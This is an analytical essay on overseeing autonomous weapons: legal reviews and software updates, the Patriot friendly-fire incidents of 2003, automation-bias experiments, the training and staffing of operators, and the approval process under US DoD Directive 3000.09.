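The reviewer of an ordinary missile can leave most questions of distinction, proportionality and precaution to the commander who will fire it. An autonomous weapon does part of the commander's work, so its reviewer must also assess how the army divides that work between people and the machine. If the weapon selects the target, the reviewer has to judge whether it does so well enough. If it cannot detect civilians beside the target, the reviewer has to ask who will check for them and whether that person can know enough before launch.

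A legal review requires test results that a lawyer can use. An engineer may report that a recogniser has an average precision of 0.82, which is meaningful to other engineers but doesn't tell a lawyer whether the weapon attacks ambulances. The lawyer needs to know which civilian objects the recogniser mistakes for targets, how often this would happen on a typical flight, how many trials support the estimate, and which conditions nobody tested. A reviewer who saw only how Shaya's radar network performed in familiar settings could have approved it for new ones, where it was usually wrong.

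Even when reviewers have good data, the law does not give them an acceptable error rate. A lawyer can explain what the rules require, but someone with authority over the weapon must decide how many mistakes are tolerable and sign that decision.

Buchan adds that engineers often cannot explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". That seems too pessimistic, because a long run of representative trials is real evidence about the conditions it covered, even if nobody can explain the result. An explanation is most useful for predicting behaviour in untested conditions, which are common in war. If the technical experts cannot satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, Buchan suggests restricting it to defence or to stable surroundings, or requiring direct human control throughout. The last option would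 in effect approve the weapon only as a non-autonomous one. If those restrictions are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to reject the weapon.

### When an update makes a new weapon

A modified weapon may need another review, but states and scholars disagree about how large the modification must be. The UK Ministry of Defence promises a further review after any change in a system's use or capability. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life. Buchan thinks only a "material change" counts. On this view, altering software that defends a network so that it also attacks the enemy's network requires a new review, but making a drone lighter to save fuel does not.

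It is hard to judge whether retraining a recogniser counts as a material change. Retraining may cause new recognition errors even if the weapon's purpose stays the same, so engineers cannot know whether the change is material until they have tested it. A practical solution would be for the first approval to state which updates need a new review. The reviewer could require one for any new type of target or setting, and whenever the standard tests show an error rate above a stated limit. Other updates could go ahead once they passed the tests.

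That solution fails for weapons that keep learning after release. Lundgren and Wood write that such systems almost certainly cannot undergo the testing that armies need before fielding a weapon. Legal review is also difficult, because the reviewer would have approved software that no longer exists, and nobody would know when it had changed enough to need another review. A fleet that sends its data home and receives a new, fixed version every week could at least be reviewed, though this would create a lot of work for the lawyers. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, an article republished by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, draws on cyber weapons for guidance on when learning systems should trigger a review, since cyber weapons also keep changing.

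The problem is pressing in Ukraine, where small workshops and front-line units can alter drones without going through a central procurement office. A three-month review is of little use if a unit rewrites the software every two weeks. In April 2026 the ICRC brought lawyers, soldiers and engineers together in Kyiv to discuss how legal review can work when development is this scattered, according to *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026), a notice from Harvard Law School's PILAC programme.

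### Adding lorries to the target list

A reviewer might approve a drone to search for armoured vehicles in open country in daylight, because tests showed that it seldom mistakes anything else for a tank. The drone's makers might then offer a software update that adds lorries to its targets but leaves the airframe, camera and warhead unchanged.

This is a material change by any of the standards above, because the weapon will now attack a new class of object. Some of the earlier findings still hold, and the reviewer can copy them across quickly. The warhead breaks no specific prohibition and causes no more suffering than before.

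Reviewers have to reconsider whether users can direct the weapon at military objectives. Unlike a tank, a lorry is a lawful target only because of how the enemy uses it, which the camera may not be able to show. Suppose that 10 army lorries and 40 civilian ones use the roads in the search area, and that the update recognises 95% of lorries and never mistakes anything else for one. Even with this excellent recognition, if the drone attacks the first lorry it recognises, and all the lorries are equally likely to come first, there is an 80% chance that the lorry is civilian. Recognising lorries more accurately would not reduce that chance, because the weapon would still not distinguish army lorries from civilian ones.

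The reviewer could approve attacks on lorries only along a stretch of road where reconnaissance has just found nothing but military traffic, and only for the next twenty minutes or so. The reviewer could instead require an operator to choose each lorry, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in that role, or reject the update. For general use, requiring an operator to choose is probably best, since few roads stay free of civilian lorries for long. If the army also wants the narrower autonomous mode, engineers should lock it so that a crew cannot switch it on without a commander's authority.

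The reviewer also needs new test results for tanks, since the retraining may have affected those too. The ICRC (2026) is already worried that limits on targets and settings are loosening, and updates like this would loosen them further.

### Who reviews, and who can check

Few states are known to meet the obligation. The Stockholm institute SIPRI (2017) wrote that only "a very limited number of states" were known to have a formal procedure, and its compendium described those of nine countries. Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20. The protocol has more than 170 parties, so that is about one in nine at most. Other states may review weapons without announcing it, and many have small armies that seldom buy anything new. But buying a weapon triggers the duty, as developing one does, and a buyer cannot simply rely on the seller's lawyers or another state's review. Jevglevskaja's *International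 Law and Weapons Review* describes the article's implementation as poor.

Outsiders can seldom judge the reviews that do take place. States have no duty to publish them and usually keep them secret, partly because a list of a weapon's weaknesses would help an enemy. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) points out that no international body oversees compliance and that states have no agreed standards for reviews. Parties to the protocol can at least ask one another about their procedures, and Britain publishes a description of its own, which shows who is supposed to carry out a review and when, but not whether reviewers have ever rejected a weapon.

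Guidance on legal reviews has improved faster than disclosure about them. Australia published a guide to its reviews in 2024 and has convened three international expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons. Six countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, proposed shared good practices in 2022. In 2025 the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* suggested ways to adapt reviews to AI and announced a fuller set of good practices from a group of legal scholars. These efforts help states that want to do reviews well, but they don't oblige other states to start reviewing their weapons.

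### Ten days for counter-drone weapons

The Pentagon has been trying to speed up its own legal reviews. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the use of weapons and other equipment against drones that threaten American bases and infrastructure. Lawyers should generally finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and the department's components must share completed reviews, according to a press release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains that non-weapon equipment, such as a passive sensor, will not need extensive legal review. A corrected version of the memorandum, dated 5 November, sends finished reviews to the department's General Counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force (Vincent,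 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

There is a strong case for sharing legal reviews. If the Army, Navy and Air Force all buy the same interceptor, three lawyers gain little by separately establishing that its warhead is legal. Sharing also makes contradictory answers less likely and frees lawyers for harder cases. The American services were already coordinating their reviews for consistency when Lawand wrote in 2006. Slow paperwork also delays defenses against the drones now flying over bases.

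Ten days may be enough to review a jammer that resembles five earlier ones. For a gun that picks its own targets, whether ten days is enough depends largely on what counts as "necessary information". If a lawyer can insist on error rates for the place where the gun will stand, the ten days do not start until testers supply them. But according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, the memorandum also tells approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force, while the published summaries include no matching requirement for an official who approves too quickly. A lawyer who wants another month of tests will therefore feel pressure not to delay.

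Reuse becomes risky when the surroundings differ. A reviewer might approve an automatic gun for a desert base with nothing around it for miles. At a base beside a town, stray rounds could hit houses, and hobby drones or a police helicopter might fly within range, which never happened in the desert. The law may also differ, since a review for a war overseas applies humanitarian law, but other law governs most uses of force over an American town in peacetime.

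The memorandum sets clearer limits on reusing safety reviews than on reusing legal ones, at least as the press release summarises it. The services may skip a repeat safety review only for the same system, configuration and use case, and only if no material change creates a new risk. For legal reviews, the release calls only for sharing, to support "timely, consistent decisions". ExecutiveGov describes a broader principle that officials must use existing approvals to help commanders who face the same threat, but the same small drone can threaten a desert base and one beside a town. A shared review should therefore come with the software version, the test conditions and the limits on use, so that the second lawyer can spend the 10 days on what is different.

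### Do national reviews make a treaty unnecessary?

Some governments that oppose a new treaty argue that existing law, including Article 36, makes one unnecessary. Australia, which has done a lot to improve reviews, also insists that no new international law is required, according to *Australia and autonomous weapons* (2025), a campaign briefing from SafeGround. This position has some merit, because reviews cover weapons that treaty drafters didn't foresee, can start while a design is still easy to change, and can impose conditions suited to a particular weapon. Even with a treaty, reviews would still be needed to decide whether a given drone is banned.

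But the argument holds only if states carry out reviews, and most are not known to. It also depends on the judgement of officials who work for the government that wants the weapon and whose reasoning other countries cannot see. The campaign group Article 36 warns that narrow readings of the law and inconsistent results could let unacceptable weapons through. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, call the reviews "essential but insufficient", and their view carries some weight because both specialise in such reviews.

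A treaty would not automatically fix these weaknesses. A state that ignores Article 36 might ignore a new duty too, and secrecy would continue unless the treaty required reporting. The better argument for a treaty is that a review can only apply existing law. If the law does not forbid autonomous weapons that target people, an honest reviewer may have to approve one.

Under present law, careful reviewers in two countries could look at the same test results for the lorry update and disagree about whether a quiet road and a twenty-minute limit make the autonomous mode lawful. The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Under that rule, both reviewers would have to reject the autonomous mode, because an ordinary lorry is not military by nature. They would also have to reassess weapons already in service, since a change in a state's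 legal obligations calls for a new review.

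## Preparing operators to supervise the weapon

A legal reviewer may approve a weapon on the condition that an operator watches it or approves each target. This condition protects civilians only if the operator has enough information, time and training to overrule the weapon when it is wrong.

### Control and judgment

"Meaningful human control" requires people to be able to affect what the weapon does, whereas the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires them to have thought properly about using it. A commander who studies an area carefully and then sends a drone with no radio link to search it for two hours has exercised judgment, but supporters of meaningful human control disagree about whether that commander has control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes some scholars who think that proper planning under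 NATO's targeting procedures is enough, and others who want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

An army can claim to meet either standard without changing much. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as a psychologist working on the US Army's Patriot missile system. American air defences long had to be under "positive human control", a term nobody clearly defined. In Hawley's experience, this requirement had little effect on how the Army designed or used the systems, and officials considered it met if there was "a warm body" at the controls.

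Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to say what control consists of. They start from a philosophical theory of moral responsibility, on which people control their actions if they can recognise reasons and act on them, and extend it to actions carried out through machines. They propose two necessary conditions:

- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
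- Tracing: it must always be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use, who understands what it can do and their own responsibility for its effects.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy tanks but spare crews who surrender. A drone that recognises tanks perfectly but cannot detect surrender does not track the commander's reason for sparing them. But the tracking condition applies to the people, machine and procedures together, so the drone doesn't have to detect surrender by itself. An operator who can see the crew climbing out and stop the attack may be enough.

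An operator who merely presses "approve" may satisfy neither the tracking nor the tracing condition. If the screen shows only a symbol labelled "hostile vehicle" and a button, the operator would see the same symbol and press the button even if the vehicle were an ambulance, so the decision does not track the fact that matters most. Tracing also fails if the only person who knows that the recogniser confuses ambulances with troop carriers is an engineer who has no idea where the drone is. The log would show who pressed the button and when, but that operator would not have known about the recogniser's error.

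Repetition can also make an operator's approval meaningless. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiotherapy machine that often stopped with a poorly explained error message and asked the operator to press P to proceed. The errors rarely indicated a real problem, so operators got used to restarting the machine, sometimes hundreds of times a day. When it really malfunctioned, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

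The two conditions do not settle the diplomatic dispute, partly because they don't set how much a person must understand. They also don't require anyone to approve each attack. A missile searching for warships on the open sea could meet both conditions, while a drone over a town might fail both even if someone approves its attacks. This supports the American objection to one fixed rule for every weapon. But the conditions also give critics a way to show that a particular army's "appropriate" judgment is a formality.

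### How Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft

The best-documented failures of supervision involved the Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises it. Automatic mode makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, because it then fires unless an operator stops it. American Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in the war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

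The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs the first case. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado began descending towards its base in Kuwait. A symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired, as their self-defence rules allowed.

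The crew lacked several pieces of information that might have changed their minds:

- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
- The battery could send encrypted queries but had not loaded the codes for a simpler system that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power might not have answered those queries either.
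- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider picture of air traffic.
- The software classified targets using very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. A descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

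The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. In a minute the crew might have asked the neighbouring battery what it could see, but in ten seconds they could do little except decide whether to believe the symbol. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and reported no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

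Commanders then tried to add a human check, and the new procedure contributed to the second accident. As Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars*, batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. In April, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters, meaning only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its seeker to search for a missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

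Central Command gave a slightly different account. According to a Washington Post report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it said that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an incoming missile. In both accounts, the extra people did not provide an independent check. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

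### What investigators recommended

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, blamed three shortfalls: unreliable electronic identification, poor sharing of information between air defence systems, and a way of operating Patriot that suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. The identification system had already performed poorly in many exercises. The board recommended fixing it, giving operators more control over major actions, and changing the software, displays and training to match.

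The panel pointed out that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, which is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier is untrustworthy. If only one sortie in 1,000 had looked like a missile, the system would have raised about 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, so 82% of its missile warnings would have been wrong. A crew who heard that the system was "99.9% accurate" would have misjudged how far to trust those warnings.

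The Army's own board criticised training that emphasised "rote drills", and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained "to such a limited standard". Training improved slowly. Hawley observed preparations for a test of new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006. The crews completed the scheduled training without reaching the required performance, and friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still frequent in the test. By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong and was teaching operators to question its classifications. But training was not much longer, crews still changed jobs before becoming really proficient, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

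In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding instead traces the Patriot accidents to a disconnect between the soldiers who used the system and the contractors who wrote its software. He doubts that a better organisational culture in the Army could have prevented the computer malfunction. The Tornado case partly supports this, since training would not have narrowed the classification criteria or loaded the missing codes. But a crew who expected false alarms might have waited a little longer, which would probably have saved the aircraft. Training is therefore worth improving even if software problems caused much of the failure.

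### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead a person to reject it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in a survey experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain.

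Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which the aircraft's features were partly or wholly hidden and the time limit was seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing tests.

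Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated probability of changing was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with a little, and 16% for those with the most. People who were better at the task also changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right did so about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

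Half of the advice was correct by design, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The fall in changed answers at high levels of knowledge could therefore reflect better judgement or stubbornness. Horowitz and Kahn report that, among people who had done badly during practice, those who knew more about AI used its advice more accurately. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake.

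Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and civilians in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and views of AI.

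The cadets also responded sensibly to information about testing. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, whether it was supposedly a person or an AI. But an exaggerated claim about a weapon's testing could therefore make good officers trust it too much.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and treats this as a sign that people distrust algorithms. That figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include trials in which cadets kept a correct answer after the AI had agreed with it. The paper describes counting only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but its 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice.

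The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is some evidence that military education helps, but people were not randomly assigned to receive it. West Point selects its students, the civilians took the survey three years earlier, and the cadets got a small amount of course credit. The cadets also weren't tired, frightened or under attack. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and the other recent research they cite on cadets and officers is mostly about attitudes to AI. Armies are therefore designing supervision with very little evidence from the people who will supervise the weapons.

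### What a careless reviewer lets through

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets 20 through, while one who catches 20% lets 80 through. Both reviewers produce a record in which a person approved every attack. If they also approve all 900 correct targets, 2.2% of the careful reviewer's approvals are wrong, compared with 8.2% of the careless one's.

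A more accurate machine can produce worse results if it makes people less attentive. Suppose a machine makes 100 wrong proposals and the reviewer catches 80% of them, so 20 get through. Engineers then halve the wrong proposals to 50, but the reviewer, now used to the machine being right, catches only 20%, so 40 get through. These figures are invented, but the effect is plausible. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

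A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers fail for different reasons. If each independently catches 80% of 100 errors, only four get through. If both look at the same misleading symbol, the second may catch almost none of the errors the first missed. Similarly, the Patriot batteries and command centre reportedly all made the same mistake about the F/A-18.

### How many weapons one person can supervise

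If 20 weapons each need a decision within the same minute and each decision takes 15 seconds, one supervisor can make four. If the other 16 weapons are designed to fire without a decision, they select their own targets and the supervisor mostly just watches. If they are designed to hold fire, civilians are safer, but the army loses 16 opportunities to attack and its commanders will be tempted to demand faster approvals. Covering all 20 would take five supervisors working without a pause.

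Planning for the average minute is not enough either. Suppose each of the 20 weapons independently has a one-in-ten chance of needing a decision in any given minute. The supervisor then faces an average of two requests a minute, half of what one person can handle. But more than four requests will arrive in about 4% of minutes, or two to three times an hour. Real requests would bunch together much more, because drones that reach a column of vehicles will all find targets at once. The supervisor will be idle for most of the flight, then overwhelmed when these requests arrive together.

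Long idle periods are themselves a problem. The general who commissioned the Army's study of the Patriot accidents asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect anyone monitoring an automated system to stay vigilant for long periods. Operators who have not been actively involved are also slower to notice problems and regain control.

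### Displays that let people disagree

A useful display gives the operator evidence that could contradict the machine. For the crew that shot down the Tornado, this might have included the aircraft's speed and descent, a list of other objects that fly that way, and a warning that one set of identification codes was missing. With that warning, the lack of a reply would have been much weaker evidence of an enemy. The display should also show what the next command will do. If the battalion officer's screen had shown that readying a launcher would cause it to fire, the F/A-18's pilot might have lived.

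Designers could also hide the machine's classification until the operator has recorded a first opinion, as Horowitz and Kahn did in their experiment. They did this to measure the effect of advice and did not test whether it reduces errors, but the method would at least show an army how often its operators change their opinion to match the machine's. It takes a few seconds, so it suits a slow drone better than missile defence.

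The general case for such displays is fairly good. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an algorithm's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that demand too much mental effort, can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Adding warnings does not always help. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes an Air France crew who failed to recognise that their aircraft was stalling, partly because a flood of alerts made it hard to understand what was happening. A weapon's display therefore has to be tested on real crews, including tired and busy ones.

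### Training people to refuse

Operators need to know the specific mistakes testers have found in their weapon. If its recogniser confuses buses with troop carriers in low light, operators should see dozens of examples and learn which details distinguish them. Patriot crews had practised against generic threats, but not against threats specific to Iraq, and they had not practised recognising false alarms. The Army later added cases like those of 2003, but the errors returned when tests departed from the script, which suggests that crews had learned the examples better than the general skill. This is why the Defense Science Board, in a passage Hawley quotes, asked for confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

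A short introductory course could do harm. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a little experience of AI were more likely to follow its advice than people with almost none. The survey did not test a course, so it only suggests this risk. A sensible precaution is to measure how well trainees catch errors before and after the course.

Operators also need practice in rejecting targets. Instructors can mix false targets into simulator sessions, without announcing how many, and score both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. Scoring only wrong approvals would teach operators to refuse everything, which could be fatal for a crew under missile attack. A reliable score requires many false targets. If an operator catches 16 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

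Lyell and Coiera's finding about varying accuracy gives some reason to expect that regular exposure to errors keeps operators alert. There is no good evidence yet that practice in refusing recommendations carries over from a simulator to combat. It probably won't if commanders punish operators for missed targets but never for bad approvals, so an army should also protect operators who refuse a recommendation for a stated reason and turn out to be wrong.

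### Staffing and recertification

An army can set staffing ratios by timing crews in realistic trials. It should count the decisions that arrive in the busiest minutes, measure how long a careful decision takes, and leave time for radio calls and confusion. If each weapon needs one 15-second decision in the busiest minute, a limit of three weapons per supervisor would leave a quarter of that minute free. If the army launches more weapons than its supervisors can handle, the extra ones should hold fire until a supervisor is available.

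The US Navy's experience with Aegis, a ship-based air defence system similar to Patriot, shows both the value and the limits of using more operators. According to Kahn and colleagues, several qualified sailors help to identify each aircraft, and Navy doctrine favours human decisions over automated ones. Nonetheless, in 1988 the crew of an Aegis ship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. Larger crews can bring in more information, but their members can also reinforce one another's mistakes, even when the system is correct.

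Recertifying operators after updates matters because an update can immediately make their knowledge of a weapon's faults out of date. An army could tie each operator's certificate to a software version. When an update changes the recogniser, the controls or the target list, the operator would have to pass a short exercise on the changes before using the new version. An hour in a simulator would probably be practical, though a full course every month would not.

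Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend requalifying operators where the technology warrants it, and the US Army's experience with Patriot supports this. Army evaluators concluded that the Patriot software tested in 2006 demanded more of operators than the existing training standard provided. According to Hawley, the request to release the software mostly did not address the problem. Tesla took an even lighter approach in December 2023, when it recalled two million cars to make drivers more attentive while using its driver-assistance system. It sent out a software update with a written summary that drivers could skip, and required no training. American regulators opened a new investigation four months later. Both cases show how easily an organisation can change a machine without checking that its users understand the change, though neither shows how often operators need retesting.

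### When there is no time to refuse

None of these procedures can give an operator more time than the weapon or the enemy allows. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for crews to ask permission, though Iraq fortunately fired no more of them.

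Hawley accepts that some attacks, such as a large salvo of ballistic missiles, require nearly autonomous defences, and that a supervisor who intervenes too much could get people killed. In such cases people exercise real judgement earlier, when they decide where to put the battery, what its software counts as a missile, which air corridors to keep safe and when to switch on automatic mode. An army should assess those decisions rather than treat a sailor or soldier with three seconds to react as the safeguard.

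Testers can find out when supervision has become nominal by measuring the time between an alert and the last moment at which a person could stop the attack, then comparing it with the time trained crews need to check the evidence and refuse. If most crews cannot do this in time, the army should test and approve the weapon as though nobody were supervising it, even if the weapon formally waits for approval. According to Kahn and colleagues, in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken engagement.

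Orders can make supervision nominal even when operators have plenty of time. Early accounts of Israel's Lavender system attributed its results to twenty-second approvals. Kahn and colleagues think those accounts were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, giving each operator ten minutes instead of twenty seconds might have changed little, because an operator who correctly judged a target to be doubtful would still have been allowed to approve it.

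## Approving development and fielding

Someone must decide whether the armed forces may field a weapon, even after it has test results, a legal review and a crew training plan. The US Department of Defense has published an unusually detailed procedure for this decision. Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding.

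The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, though many people believe it does, and it never uses the phrase "human in the loop". People can exercise the "appropriate" judgment it calls for by deciding where, when and for how long to switch the weapon on. If every attack needed approval, no autonomous weapon could qualify, and the officials would have nothing to review. The directive also does not ban autonomous weapons that target people.

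Official statements help sustain the belief, such as the Pentagon's assurance, reported by NDTV, that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". If accurate, the assurance describes current practice, which can change even if the directive does not.

### The two reviews

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development starts. Formal development starts at the milestone where the Pentagon commits to engineering the weapon for the largest programmes, and after the preliminary design review for others. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and military planners supports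 these officials.

The first review deals mostly with designs and plans, and the second with what the weapon and its crews can actually do.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows it | Equipment, procedures and training have demonstrably allowed it |
| Time, area and other limits | The weapon is designed to stay within the commander's intentions, or else to stop or ask an operator | No separate item |
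| Risk to people and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimises both | Protections are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct faults |
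| Crews | No separate item | Training is adequate, and the controls are easy for trained operators to understand |
| AI principles | Plans exist for following the Pentagon's AI principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A further legal review is complete |

The two empty cells in the last column matter for weapons that the Pentagon buys ready-made. A weapon that the department develops and then fields needs both reviews, but a finished drone from a commercial supplier may need only the second, which has no specific item about time, area or bystanders. Reviewers could still ask about these, because the directive's general policy requires every autonomous weapon to stay within suitable limits, but adding the questions to the list would be safer.

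The list also sets no numerical thresholds. Tests must meet a "sufficient standard" given the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, and the officials decide what is sufficient. That is reasonable for a policy that covers both missile defences and attack drones. But the directive does not require the officials to record the error rate they accepted, so an investigator might later be unable to tell how many mistakes the three signatories considered tolerable.

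An approval covers only the weapon and uses that the officials reviewed. If the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, the new version has to go through both reviews again. Adding lorries to the targets of a tank-hunting drone would very probably count as a substantial change.

### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

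- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, or bases with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

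The two exemptions for defensive weapons apply only if the weapon targets "materiel", the military term for equipment. A sentry gun that selects people as targets would therefore need senior approval even with an operator watching it. Exempt weapons still need testing, legal review and trained operators.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need" if the vice chairman or one of the three under secretaries asks. The directive does not define urgency, set an expiry date for the waiver or require a review once the emergency is over. The separate duties to test the weapon and check its legality still apply.

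An emergency route is defensible because troops under a new kind of attack may need a weapon within days, but a temporary exception could last for the weapon's whole service life. Congress has since added a check in Section 1061 of the 2026 defence act, which AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* lists as enacted. The section provides for notification of waivers under the directive, which helps legislators find out about a waiver but doesn't make it expire.

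### A gun and a drone on the flowchart

The directive includes a flowchart for working out whether a weapon needs senior review. Suppose the Navy proposes a new close-in gun that shoots down missiles while a sailor watches, and the Army proposes an explosive drone that searches ten square kilometres for armoured vehicles without further instructions.

| Question | Ship's gun | Searching drone |
|---|---|---|
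| Does an earlier approval cover it, or is it meant only for semi-autonomous use? | No | No |
| Is it a supervised weapon that defends people on a ship, vehicle or base by attacking equipment? | Yes: no senior review | No |
| Is it a supervised weapon that defends uncrewed craft by attacking equipment? | Not reached | No |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? | Not reached | No: senior review |

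The gun goes through the ordinary purchasing process. If the sailor could not stop it in time to prevent unacceptable damage, it would no longer be operator-supervised and so would lose its exemption.

The drone has to go through both reviews. At the first, officials might ask what keeps it inside its ten square kilometres and whether the test plan includes snow, decoys and civilian tractors. At the second, they would need the test results. They could approve it for open country but not for towns, since approval depends partly on the surroundings it is meant for.

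The Army could avoid both reviews by requiring an operator to select each vehicle. This is a real safeguard if the drone has no autonomous mode. If its software could still search by itself, the exemption would depend on the Army's intention not to use it that way. Officials are supposed to document such decisions, and commanders may not use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without approval. But the working group doesn't advise on whether a weapon needs review unless a service asks, so a service that judges its own drone exempt might never get a second opinion.

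Another gap is that a service in a hurry could call a combat trial an experiment. The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". A prototype used against a real enemy should still count as fielded, and the definition expressly includes prototyping efforts.

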